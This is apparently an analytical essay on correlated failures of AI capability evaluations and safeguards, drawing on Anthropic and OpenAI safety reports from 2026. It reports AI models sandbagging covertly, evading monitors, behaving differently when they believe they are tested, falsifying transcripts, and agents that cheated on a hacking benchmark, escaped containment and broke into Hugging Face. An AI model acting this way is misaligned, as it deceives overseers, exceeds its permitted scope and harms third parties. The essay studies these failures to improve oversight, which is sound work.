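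In a separate judgment on biology, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help amateurs make known weapons but placed it below the second threshold, which concerns novel weapons. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic ran the 16-hour crop disease exercise with Mythos 5 before repeating it with Mythos 5.1. In the first run, two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist beat all three pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

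Because of these doubts, Anthropic blocked Fable from answering most biology and chemistry questions, and planned a separate program to give vetted researchers access to Mythos. If its tests had made the model look harmless in biology, Anthropic would have had no reason to do either. The hacking restrictions would have remained, but Fable would have answered the public's biology questions, except the narrow set about weapons that Anthropic's earlier classifiers already blocked.

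Claude Opus 5, a cheaper general model from later in the summer, is close to this situation. Anthropic gave it the same two biology ratings as Mythos 5, at the first threshold but below the second. But *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology questions for Opus 5 are not sent to another model, unlike those for Fable, because Anthropic says Opus 5 is less dangerous in that area.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
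|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The public | Vetted organizations | The public |
| Offensive hacking requests | Go to an older model | Answered for vetted defenders | Go to an older model |
| Research biology requests | Go to an older model | Answered for vetted biologists | Answered, apart from those about weapons |

Anthropic may well be right about Opus 5, but if not, the public can already ask it research questions that Fable would not answer.

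Fable's safeguards also depend on a judgment about what another model can do. At launch, Anthropic's apps passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which Axios said lacked the reasoning ability to carry out the high-risk ones. If tests had missed a dangerous biology skill in Opus 4.8, Fable's classifiers could have correctly flagged a misuser's questions, and the apps would still have sent them to a model able to answer them. Opus 4.8's own refusals and narrower classifiers would then have been the remaining protection. The API refuses flagged requests by default, which avoids this problem.

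Anthropic has kept the restrictions but made them more precise. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says the latest classifiers trigger 85 percent less often on harmless medical and elementary biology questions. They still send professional research questions to Opus models. By November, vetted organizations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate programs for security and life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

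### Partial misses

Tests can underestimate a model's ability without missing it completely. Suppose a model could replace a scarce specialist in developing a novel weapon, but Anthropic's tests show only that it could help an amateur make a known one. The model would still get ASL-3 classifiers, vetting for exemptions, the bug bounty and ASL-3 security.

In the earlier worked example, each of three layers let an attempt through with probability 0.1 when strong and 0.5 at baseline. If a partial miss left each layer at 0.3, the chance of passing all three would be 0.027, compared with 0.125 at baseline. With the same one-in-ten chance of a miss, the overall chance of harm would fall from 0.0134 to 0.0036, or by nearly three quarters. These numbers are again illustrative, but they show why the size of a test's error matters.

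Real safeguards might do worse than this example suggests, because they would face different attackers. Anthropic's safeguards for the first threshold mainly protect against amateurs who need months of help. A model past the second threshold could help well-funded expert teams, some state-backed, that ASL-3 security doesn't claim to stop. Such a team might also need answers that look like ordinary research, which a classifier for known weapons wouldn't flag.

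In February, Anthropic's only listed protection specifically against novel weapons was to keep monitoring what its models could do. It judged that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for novel weapons, and mentioned classifiers only as something it might add later. If that judgment had been wrong, Opus 4.6 would have had protections against known weapons but none designed for novel ones.

Anthropic was more cautious in later decisions. It restricted biology on both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 even though it judged that neither had crossed the second threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that companies already make many decisions about models that fall between thresholds, and proposes warning levels for that range. These could reduce the damage from a near miss, but they wouldn't help with a model that looked harmless on every test. Their value would also depend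 on who judged the evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's conclusion relied mostly on exercises with human experts, whose opinions can differ a good deal.

### Protection gained from another domain

A dangerous evaluation result in one area can lead to safeguards that also help in another. Before Fable 5, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. If the model had also had an undetected biological capability, most potential misusers couldn't have used that either.

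Anthropic's August risk report leaves hacking out of its core threat models, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls hacking the "single heaviest driver of change in the whole document", with effects on monitoring, data retention, weight security and defenses against distillation. Distillation means using a model's answers to train a copy, which wouldn't have the original's safeguards. Stored conversations and guarded weights are useful whatever the topic, so a missed biology capability does less damage when hacking tests have already led to these protections.

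Classifiers don't carry over in this way, since one built to detect software exploits won't flag a question about a biological virus. When Anthropic moved from withholding a whole model to blocking particular topics, far more people could use it for harmless work, but the company also became more dependent on knowing which topics were dangerous.

### Protection outside the developer

Other organizations can also help prevent a misuser from causing an epidemic. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and this screening doesn't depend on how an AI model scored on its tests. The Frontier Model Forum also lists better disease surveillance, for instance through wastewater, and more protective equipment as defenses. The misuser would still have to do laboratory work that often fails.

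These protections stay in place when an evaluation misses a capability, but the capability itself might weaken them. In Anthropic's test of evading DNA screening, Mythos 5 produced workable designs for two of ten viruses against at least one screening method. Anthropic had set ten out of ten as the threshold for even low concern, and it distrusts the test's grader. If a model's ability to evade screening went unnoticed, DNA companies would also get no warning to improve their screening.

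The most familiar outside protection against hacking is the software patch. Once customers have installed the fix for a flaw, attackers can't use that flaw, however capable their model is. But this works only if customers install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Axios reported that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly disclosed flaw in Windows.

Patching also benefits from correct test results. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to software defenders early because it knew how well the model could hack, and the defenders used it to secure important systems. If Anthropic's tests had missed that ability, defenders would have continued their ordinary patching without the head start. Anthropic considers biology harder to defend than software, so outside protections probably compensate less for a missed biological capability.

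### Openly released weights

A missed capability does the most damage when a developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone can then download the model and run it privately. The developer can't make these users keep a classifier, prove who they are or store their conversations. Some companies that build on open models add classifiers, but someone who wants to misuse the model can run it without them.

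The protections inside the model are also easier to remove, since anyone can fine-tune away the refusal training. Filtering the training data is more useful because it may prevent the model from learning the skill at all. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that users can get around the filter by supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt or through fine-tuning. A model can also sometimes combine harmless ideas into dangerous ones.

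In the worked example, the overall chance of harm was 0.0134 when a missed capability left three baseline layers in place. Suppose the developer instead publishes the weights of any model that passes its tests and keeps the others behind the strong stack. If a misuser can strip every safeguard from a published model, every attempt to misuse a missed capability gets through. The overall chance of harm rises to about 0.101, more than seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from cases where the tests missed the capability.

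Open release lets many more researchers examine a model, and one of them may notice a capability the developer missed. If the developer still controls the weights, it can respond by suspending the model or adding classifiers. After an open release, it can correct its own copy and warn DNA companies and governments, but people who have downloaded the original can keep using it.

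## Causes that weaken evaluations and safeguards together

If the developer in the biological weapons example had run its strongest safeguards on every model, whatever the evaluations showed, missing the capability would not have left any of those safeguards off. But the evaluations and safeguards could still fail on the same model, because a single cause can weaken both directly.

If evaluations miss a capability because nobody had thought of the threat, nobody will have trained a classifier to recognize it either. A classifier that blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests in its developer's trials might then block almost none of the attempts to use that capability, even while working normally. The developer would be wrong to expect the 99 percent rate to hold for those attempts.

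### A shared list of threats

Before developers can test for a threat or block it, they have to describe it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, reports that OpenAI wrote three detailed scenarios for biological weapons at the High threshold, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and uses them to test its safeguards. OpenAI is preparing four more for the Critical threshold, and held a two-day workshop with 25 experts in science and biosecurity to help with them. The experts' advice helped OpenAI decide which evaluations to run and added to the safeguards it was considering. Consulting good experts on both is sensible, but a route to harm that none of them thought of would probably be missing from the evaluations and the safeguards alike.

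OpenAI's misuse filter starts with fast classifiers that decide whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Flagged conversations go to a slower model, which compares them with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. A dangerous conversation on another subject might never reach the slower model. OpenAI checks the filter on examples that experts and staff have validated. These checks provide good evidence about how the filter handles listed threats, but only weak evidence about how it handles others.

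OpenAI concentrates on biological evaluations because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for chemistry too. These evaluations might therefore miss a model that is unusually good at chemistry. But the filter's list is broader and includes chemistry, so the filter need not fail when the evaluations do.

OpenAI also keeps Astra's training to refuse biological requests separate from the training of its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". This should help when somebody disguises a familiar request, because the classifier may catch one that the model fails to recognize. It helps much less when the policy that both enforce omits the threat.

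Software engineers have encountered the same problem. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, describe an experiment in which programmers worked from three specifications, each in a different language. The specifications looked independent, but one person had written all three, so any misunderstanding that person had could have ended up in each of them.

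### Shared evidence

Leading models work through a problem in writing, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use it during testing, when it may show whether a model with a low score was really trying. After release, monitors read it for signs that the model is doing something it shouldn't. If the chain of thought stops reflecting what the model is doing, both the review of test results and the monitoring get worse.

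OpenAI relies on models' reasoning in both its evaluations and its safeguards. Its monitoring of Astra's tool use inside the company covers evaluations and training, and it runs a similar system on customers' use. Outside evaluators also rely on models' reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute planned to monitor it during hacking evaluations, but when the institute tested Astra, up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated attacks.

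Astra's reasoning is also less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even when nobody gives it a reason to hide anything. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that often leaves out what a monitor needs. Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning. The institute estimated Astra's time horizon on competition mathematics problems under this condition at about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before. Astra followed the institute's instructions about the form of its reasoning in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol. Following such instructions is harmless in itself, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead a reader.

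Monitors can also read a model's actions, which limits the harm from losing readable reasoning. OpenAI expects that many highly destructive actions would expose a model even if it wrote no reasoning. Actions are much less useful for judging a test score, because a genuine failure and a deliberate one can look the same. Losing readable reasoning is therefore most serious for sandbagging, where developers have little other evidence.

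OpenAI has released many of its tests of how easily monitors can read a model, so that other developers can report comparable results. It considers it an open question whether chain-of-thought monitoring can remain a reliable safety layer.

### Shared graders and monitors

Developers increasingly use one AI model to grade or monitor another. In its work on Astra, OpenAI used an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to search Astra's reasoning for signs that it was adjusting its behavior to a test. OpenAI used Sol as the monitor in its readability tests and also to judge whether simulated tasks looked realistic, so a blind spot in Sol could affect several results in separate parts of the safety report.

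A monitor can also serve as both an evaluation tool and a safeguard. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and used its misalignment monitor to flag misbehavior. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehavior and Sol 73 times. This is encouraging, but the monitor may miss some kinds of misbehavior. If it does, Astra would look better in the replay than it should, and a similar monitor would probably miss the same behavior after release. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than the absolute numbers if the monitor detects misbehavior about equally well in both, but Astra's less informative reasoning gives some reason to doubt that it does.

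OpenAI took more care to avoid overlap in its jailbreak tests. AI attackers wrote the test prompts, and half came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training. Good results on that half are less likely to come from Astra having learned the patterns in one attacker's prompts.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* lists collusion between models assigned to oversee one another as a possible way for several safety techniques to fail at once. The argument is theoretical, and shared blind spots seem more pressing for now because they can occur without any model intending them.

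### Models that behave differently when watched

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples included a statement that it might be in a test. At the next setting down, the rate was 41 percent, compared with 28 percent for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness of testing and the short testing period, low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

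The rate was lower in OpenAI's replay of internal coding tasks, at 9.6 percent, but it had been only 0.76 percent in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is only partly reassuring, because excluding those tasks doesn't remove any awareness that a model leaves unstated.

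A model's awareness of testing can distort a developer's view of its safeguards as well as its view of the model. Developers measure a monitor by staging misbehavior and counting how often the monitor catches it. If a model is easier to read in these trials than in ordinary use, the developer will overestimate the monitor. When OpenAI asked Astra to be harder to monitor, it was, on average, but it seemed unable to become easier to monitor on request. So Astra probably can't make a monitor look better by being unusually open during a test, but a model could still cause a developer to overestimate the monitor by being as readable as usual in tests and harder to read afterwards.

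Monitoring may also make a model behave better, since a model that avoids harm whenever it thinks someone is watching is safe for as long as it thinks so. This is a reason to monitor as much as possible. OpenAI's monitoring of customers' use is broad but incomplete. For some requests, the system can raise an alert but can't connect the steps of a task or pause the conversation.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a model may behave worse when it thinks its environment isn't real. In the UK institute's simulated hacking challenges, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope, and it frequently considered whether the environment was simulated. The institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's behavior.

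### Undetected underperformance in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also instructed Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on evaluations while avoiding detection. A monitor designed to spot sandbagging caught few cases or none, depending on the test, although the same kind of monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's attempts on questions about dangerous knowledge. Part of OpenAI's production monitoring system caught hardly any of Astra's attempts. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

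Astra's skill doesn't explain all of this. The production monitor caught almost nothing on the dangerous-knowledge questions, even when OpenAI hadn't told the models to hide, and it did as badly with Sol. OpenAI built the monitor mainly to catch harmful actions, and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't look like a harmful action.

In separate tests, OpenAI told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage without monitors detecting them. Astra sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors, but it was much less successful against monitors that OpenAI had tailored to the task and given access to both its reasoning and its actions. In one of the main sabotage tests, it almost never evaded such a monitor.

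OpenAI emphasizes that these were mostly adversarial tests, in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also saw no evidence that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, which would limit evasion mostly to tasks the model can do without written reasoning. Astra didn't conceal its sandbagging when OpenAI told it only that a monitor was reading its reasoning. In a different test, though, Astra occasionally evaded a monitor after merely learning about it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company takes the trend seriously and needs ways to check alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

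The LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that several of the reassurances are unjustified, including the one about hidden reasoning, and that some of the behavior OpenAI counts as better alignment may be a warning sign. The objection about hidden reasoning is fair, because OpenAI's testers only failed to bring out an ability. OpenAI accepts for its capability evaluations that such a result sets only a lower bound on what a model can do.

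The tests show that Astra can mislead both its evaluators and its monitors, but they provide little evidence that it is inclined to. A developer that used monitors to check for sandbagging would still be wrong to count the evaluation and the monitor as two independent protections.

### Programs that fail together

The best-known experiment on shared errors is Knight and Leveson's 1986 comparison of 27 programs, mentioned earlier. Each program had to read simulated radar data for an imaginary missile defense system and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two universities wrote the programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Every program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before the million-case trial. In that trial, Knight and Leveson checked its answers against those of another program that had already survived several million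 tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

The students made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Several students missed one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from the two universities shared faults. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

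Knight and Leveson suggested another cause besides the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. Testing may remove unusual mistakes and leave the ones that most people make. If that also happens with AI safeguards, testing each layer thoroughly will reduce failures, but a larger share of the remaining ones could affect several layers.

The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said they didn't know whether the result would extend to other programs, and they didn't conclude that multiple versions were useless. Some supporters of the method criticized the work anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method was expensive, so it was mostly used in safety-critical systems. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that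 people are experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap. The benefit will depend partly on whether different language models make the same mistakes.

### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed substantially more often when both were individually accurate, or when they shared a developer or underlying architecture. Models may therefore be converging on the same errors as they improve. Part of the agreement could also arise because some wrong answers are nearly right, and any good model would be likely to choose them.

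*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similar models are by how much their mistakes overlap, and found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A developer that grades a model with a closely related one may therefore get a grader that misses the same mistakes and scores the model's answers too generously.

Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Human forecasters typically have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3. The result hardly changed after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might already have seen. Forecasting is very different from spotting dangerous requests,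 but the result is a good reason not to assume that models from different companies make independent judgments.

### Errors that safeguards share

Yang's October 2026 study, which found that two AI judges missed many of the same dangerous actions, also compared AI judges with a simpler safeguard, a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for particular patterns. The rules and four AI judges each assessed 1,119 labeled actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command that deletes a database. A safeguard should have blocked 560 of these actions.

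All six pairs of judges had significantly correlated misses, with a median correlation of 0.43. The four pairs that combined the rules with a judge had a median correlation of 0.01, and none of their correlations was significant. In these figures, an action counts as missed if the safeguard only referred it to a human. Yang also calculated that two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus a judge to between 1.9 and 2.1.

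Yang added a judge from another company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it helped little. Its misses correlated with the other judges' misses about as strongly as those judges' misses correlated with one another. Whether two safeguards work in different ways seems to matter more than which company made them.

Safeguards that work differently can still fail together when a case is hard for all of them. Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent, because there were too few joint misses to establish that and no attacker was trying to exploit them. On a separate collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases, the rules and judges were only about midway between independence and complete dependence.

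In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) studied seven defenses against jailbreaks on two older open models. They first ran the same attack twice on a model with no defenses. The two runs succeeded on many of the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62. They used this as a baseline because two defenses can both fail on the requests that are easiest to jailbreak without sharing a weakness. No pair of defenses had a correlation detectably above this baseline.

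When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how easily each request succeeded against the undefended model, 71 percent of the association disappeared among pairs that didn't include the guard classifier, a separate AI model. Yang made a similar estimate for the AI judges and got 32 to 62 percent, depending on the method. Neither study could establish how much of the remaining correlation came from a flaw that the safeguards shared.

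The strength of a single layer also depended heavily on the attacker. The guard classifier cut one attack's success rate from 74 percent to 3 percent, but another attack, with about a thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19 percent of the time. A developer that had tried only the first attack would have greatly overestimated its best layer.

### Measuring evaluation misses and safeguard failures together

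These studies compare models with each other or safeguards with each other. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often a missed capability coincides with the failure of a safeguard running at full strength. Yang found only one earlier measurement of correlated failure in a stack of AI defenses, and it covered only jailbreak defenses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* deliberately leaves safety evaluations out of its comparison.

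OpenAI's sandbagging test comes closest to measuring how evaluations and safeguards fail together. It took questions that Astra answered wrongly only when instructed to underperform, and recorded how often a monitor noticed. This estimates how often the monitor fails when the evaluation has failed. But the monitor was checking the test itself, and nobody was trying to misuse the model. The test also doesn't measure how often the monitor fails when an evaluation misses a capability for more ordinary reasons, such as weak elicitation.

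Like any measurement of an evaluation's miss rate, a fuller study would need models already known to have a dangerous ability. Researchers could plant abilities in models, much as the red team planted sandbagging in the auditing game. One team would evaluate each model without knowing what was in it, and record whether it had reached the capability threshold. Another team would try to misuse the same ability with the safeguards running. The results for 200 such models might look like this invented example:

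| | Safeguards held | Safeguards failed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation found the ability | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| Evaluation missed the ability | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The evaluation and the safeguards each fail on a tenth of the models. If these failures were independent, both would fail on about two models, but in the example both fail on ten. The safeguards fail on half of the models whose ability the evaluation missed, but on only about 6 percent of the others.

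Researchers would have to run the safeguards at full strength on every model, because otherwise their results would include the effect of gating. They could then repeat the exercise with the safeguards the developer would have chosen after each evaluation, and the difference would show how much gating added. They would also need a baseline like Alotaibi and Ahmed's, since some abilities may be hard both to detect and to block even if the two layers share no flaw.

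Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that attacking each layer separately doesn't show what an attacker could do against the whole system. The misuse team would therefore have to attack the combined safeguards and adapt when an attempt failed. The researchers would also have to decide in advance how to count unclear results. In Yang's study, five conclusions changed depending on whether referring an action to a human counted as catching it. The researchers would face the same problem with an evaluation that can't rule out a dangerous ability.

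The dependence might sometimes help. Astra scored 63 percent on one of OpenAI's biology tests, below the 80 percent that OpenAI treats as a warning sign. Astra had refused many of the questions, and its score rose to 90 percent when OpenAI counted those refusals as correct. Someone who looked only at the raw score would have underestimated the model, but a misuser would have met the same refusals until somebody found a jailbreak.

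No realistic study could prove that joint failures are extremely rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that they happen in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, researchers would need about 30,000 cases with no joint failure, and developers release only a few leading models a year. Butler and Finelli similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when software must be extremely reliable, and that subjective arguments aren't strong enough to replace experiments. A study of 200 planted abilities would be far too small to establish independence, but it could easily detect a dependence as strong as the one in the example.

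## Safeguard failures and capability findings at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Nobody has run such a study, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several safeguard failures in enough detail to ask why the layers were weak. In some cases the company seems to have underestimated what its models could do. In others, it had judged the models correctly, and the safeguards failed for unrelated reasons.

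### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a copy of a model using software tools to work through a task. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained this research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and didn't plan to release it. Some agents running Sol also took part.

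According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for a way to pass without solving the task, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed with one another were among those 198.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal service, which becomes an unofficial message board |
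| May 26 | Agents get internet access that OpenAI didn't intend; around this time an internal team sees some of this activity |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the internal service |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym but advise that the run doesn't have to stop |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity crashes the service; staff find the intrusion and rebuild the service |
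| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and connect it to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took login credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

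Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's report or its planned fixes, so most of the evidence about why the safeguards failed comes from OpenAI.

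### Why the layers were weak

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability, and the results would otherwise have partly reflected the classifiers. It already rated Sol High in cybersecurity, so it didn't think the model was harmless. Only layers of protection that block or alter the model's work interfere with a test like this, so OpenAI could have kept containment and monitoring at full strength without lowering the models' scores.

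Containment was weaker than it needed to be because OpenAI had based it on its "understanding of the threat at the time". The agents' containers had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service that did. This setup was convenient for research and probably adequate for earlier models.

The frameworks tie safeguards to evaluation results, but a developer has to choose the containment for a capability test before the test shows what the model can do. That choice always involves this kind of judgment, which may rely on results from an older model or on an estimate. If the new model is much more capable than expected, its first serious test will take place in an environment built for a weaker model.

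OpenAI also hadn't monitored every run in which a model used tools, as it acknowledged in August. It had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It says the system it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face.

Containment and monitoring were therefore both weak partly because OpenAI had misjudged where the danger was. It's less clear that OpenAI made a single mistake, since it had to decide separately how well an environment would contain the model and which work deserved the most monitoring. A correct view of the research model's hacking ability would probably have improved both decisions, but OpenAI could also have fixed either one without changing the other.

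The underestimate that weakened the containment may also have weakened the human response to the June 27 alert. OpenAI doesn't say why staff thought the run could continue, but they may have assumed that the agents couldn't get much further. Poor communication is at least part of the explanation, though, and a correct capability rating wouldn't have fixed that. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the message board that another team had seen in late May.

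### A possible missed capability

The incident may also involve a missed capability in the stricter sense. OpenAI had rated Sol High but not Critical, and its technical report gives no rating for the research model. A model can qualify as Critical in two ways, one of which is being able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The agents did something close to this without anyone giving them the goal. OpenAI concluded that agents working together can successfully attack hardened production systems.

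This doesn't show that either model was Critical, because the agents attacked one main target rather than many and started with login credentials that people had accidentally left exposed online. But Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An evaluation that gives each agent its own task and score could miss what hundreds of agents can do together.

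The failure of containment could also have spoiled the evaluation. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. They thought this wouldn't be enough because the grader would check how they had found the answer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader, but gained nothing from the attack.

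Altered records are more worrying than a score inflated by cheating, because they could hide an ability, while an inflated score would have led OpenAI to add protection. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both may be true if the transcripts and the logs are different records, but reviewers who rely on the transcripts would still need to know about the falsifications.

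### Retrospective tests of production safeguards

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether the safeguards it uses for customers would have caught the same behavior. The results were encouraging:

- Its classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers to ExploitGym tasks as unsafe.
- With the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments.
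- An automatic reviewer, which checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run that OpenAI tried.

OpenAI went further on September 1, writing that it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident.

The classifier result is the least informative, because ExploitGym asks models to write exploits. A classifier that blocks exploits would flag an agent honestly doing its assigned task as well as one attacking Hugging Face. The other two results are better evidence, although OpenAI ran the tests itself and already knew what to look for. Replaying a record also can't show what an agent would have done after the reviewer blocked it, and these agents were persistent. As a rough illustration, if a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. Those seven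 could still have helped one another with their discoveries, but each would have had far fewer agents to work with.

If OpenAI is right, its safeguards at full strength would have caught behavior that surprised the people running the evaluation. That is evidence against one kind of correlated failure, in which safeguards miss the same behavior that evaluators fail to anticipate. But OpenAI had those safeguards partly because its evaluations had worked. It deployed its first model rated High in cybersecurity in February, and says it has strengthened its protections against hacking with each launch since. The retrospective tests therefore can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had missed its models' hacking ability and never built the safeguards.

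### Astra's Critical rating

In early August, a few days of internal evaluations showed that OpenAI's next model, Astra, was much better at hacking than its predecessors. OpenAI also consulted experts, and on the evening of August 6 it concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. It announced this the next day, along with tighter isolation, limits on Astra's access to networks and tools, stronger protection of its weights, and monitoring of all its work as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new standard.

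Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI may be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was also the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but it might have seen some of those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than Sol while writing much less, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate sessions led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI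 confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. The working attacks were strong evidence for this, whereas low scores would have set only a lower bound on Astra's ability.

Several of the new protections depended on the judgment about Astra, but others had a separate cause:

| Protection | What led to it |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in training models for release | The Hugging Face incident and the judgment about Astra |
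| Monitoring of reward-based training and tool-using evaluations | A rule for every model at least as capable as Sol |
| Monitoring of Astra's other work with tools | The judgment about Astra |
| Strictest isolation for Astra | The judgment about Astra |
| Strictest isolation for other hacking-related work | The type of work |
| Limited access to Astra's advanced hacking skills | Astra's hacking ability |

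The causes were less separate than they appear in the table. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but also that the incident had shown how urgent they were. Its August 18 announcement gave both the incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down. A company that had just disclosed an attack by its own agents was probably more willing to act on a doubtful result, so Astra isn't a clean test of how the framework works when there has been no recent incident.

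If the evaluations had placed Astra at High instead, it would still have had more than baseline safeguards, probably at least those Sol had, including refusal training, classifiers and the monitoring required for models at Sol's level. But OpenAI would have had little reason to monitor all of Astra's remaining tool-based work, to pause that work, or to apply the strictest isolation to all of it. One mistaken rating could have weakened all three measures at once, much like the partial miss in the earlier worked example.

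OpenAI was also late to apply the protections to its internal work. It had to pause some of its work with Astra that didn't meet the new standard, so the model had been running under weaker controls when it already had much of its hacking ability. On July 19, more than two weeks before the judgment, agents running a different model from the same family had used material left over from the earlier attacks to regain administrator access to an internal OpenAI service. OpenAI emphasizes that this model had different later training from Astra, and later training shapes much of a model's behavior. Still, models from the same family are likely to have similar skills, and OpenAI was testing this one in an environment it couldn't keep secure.

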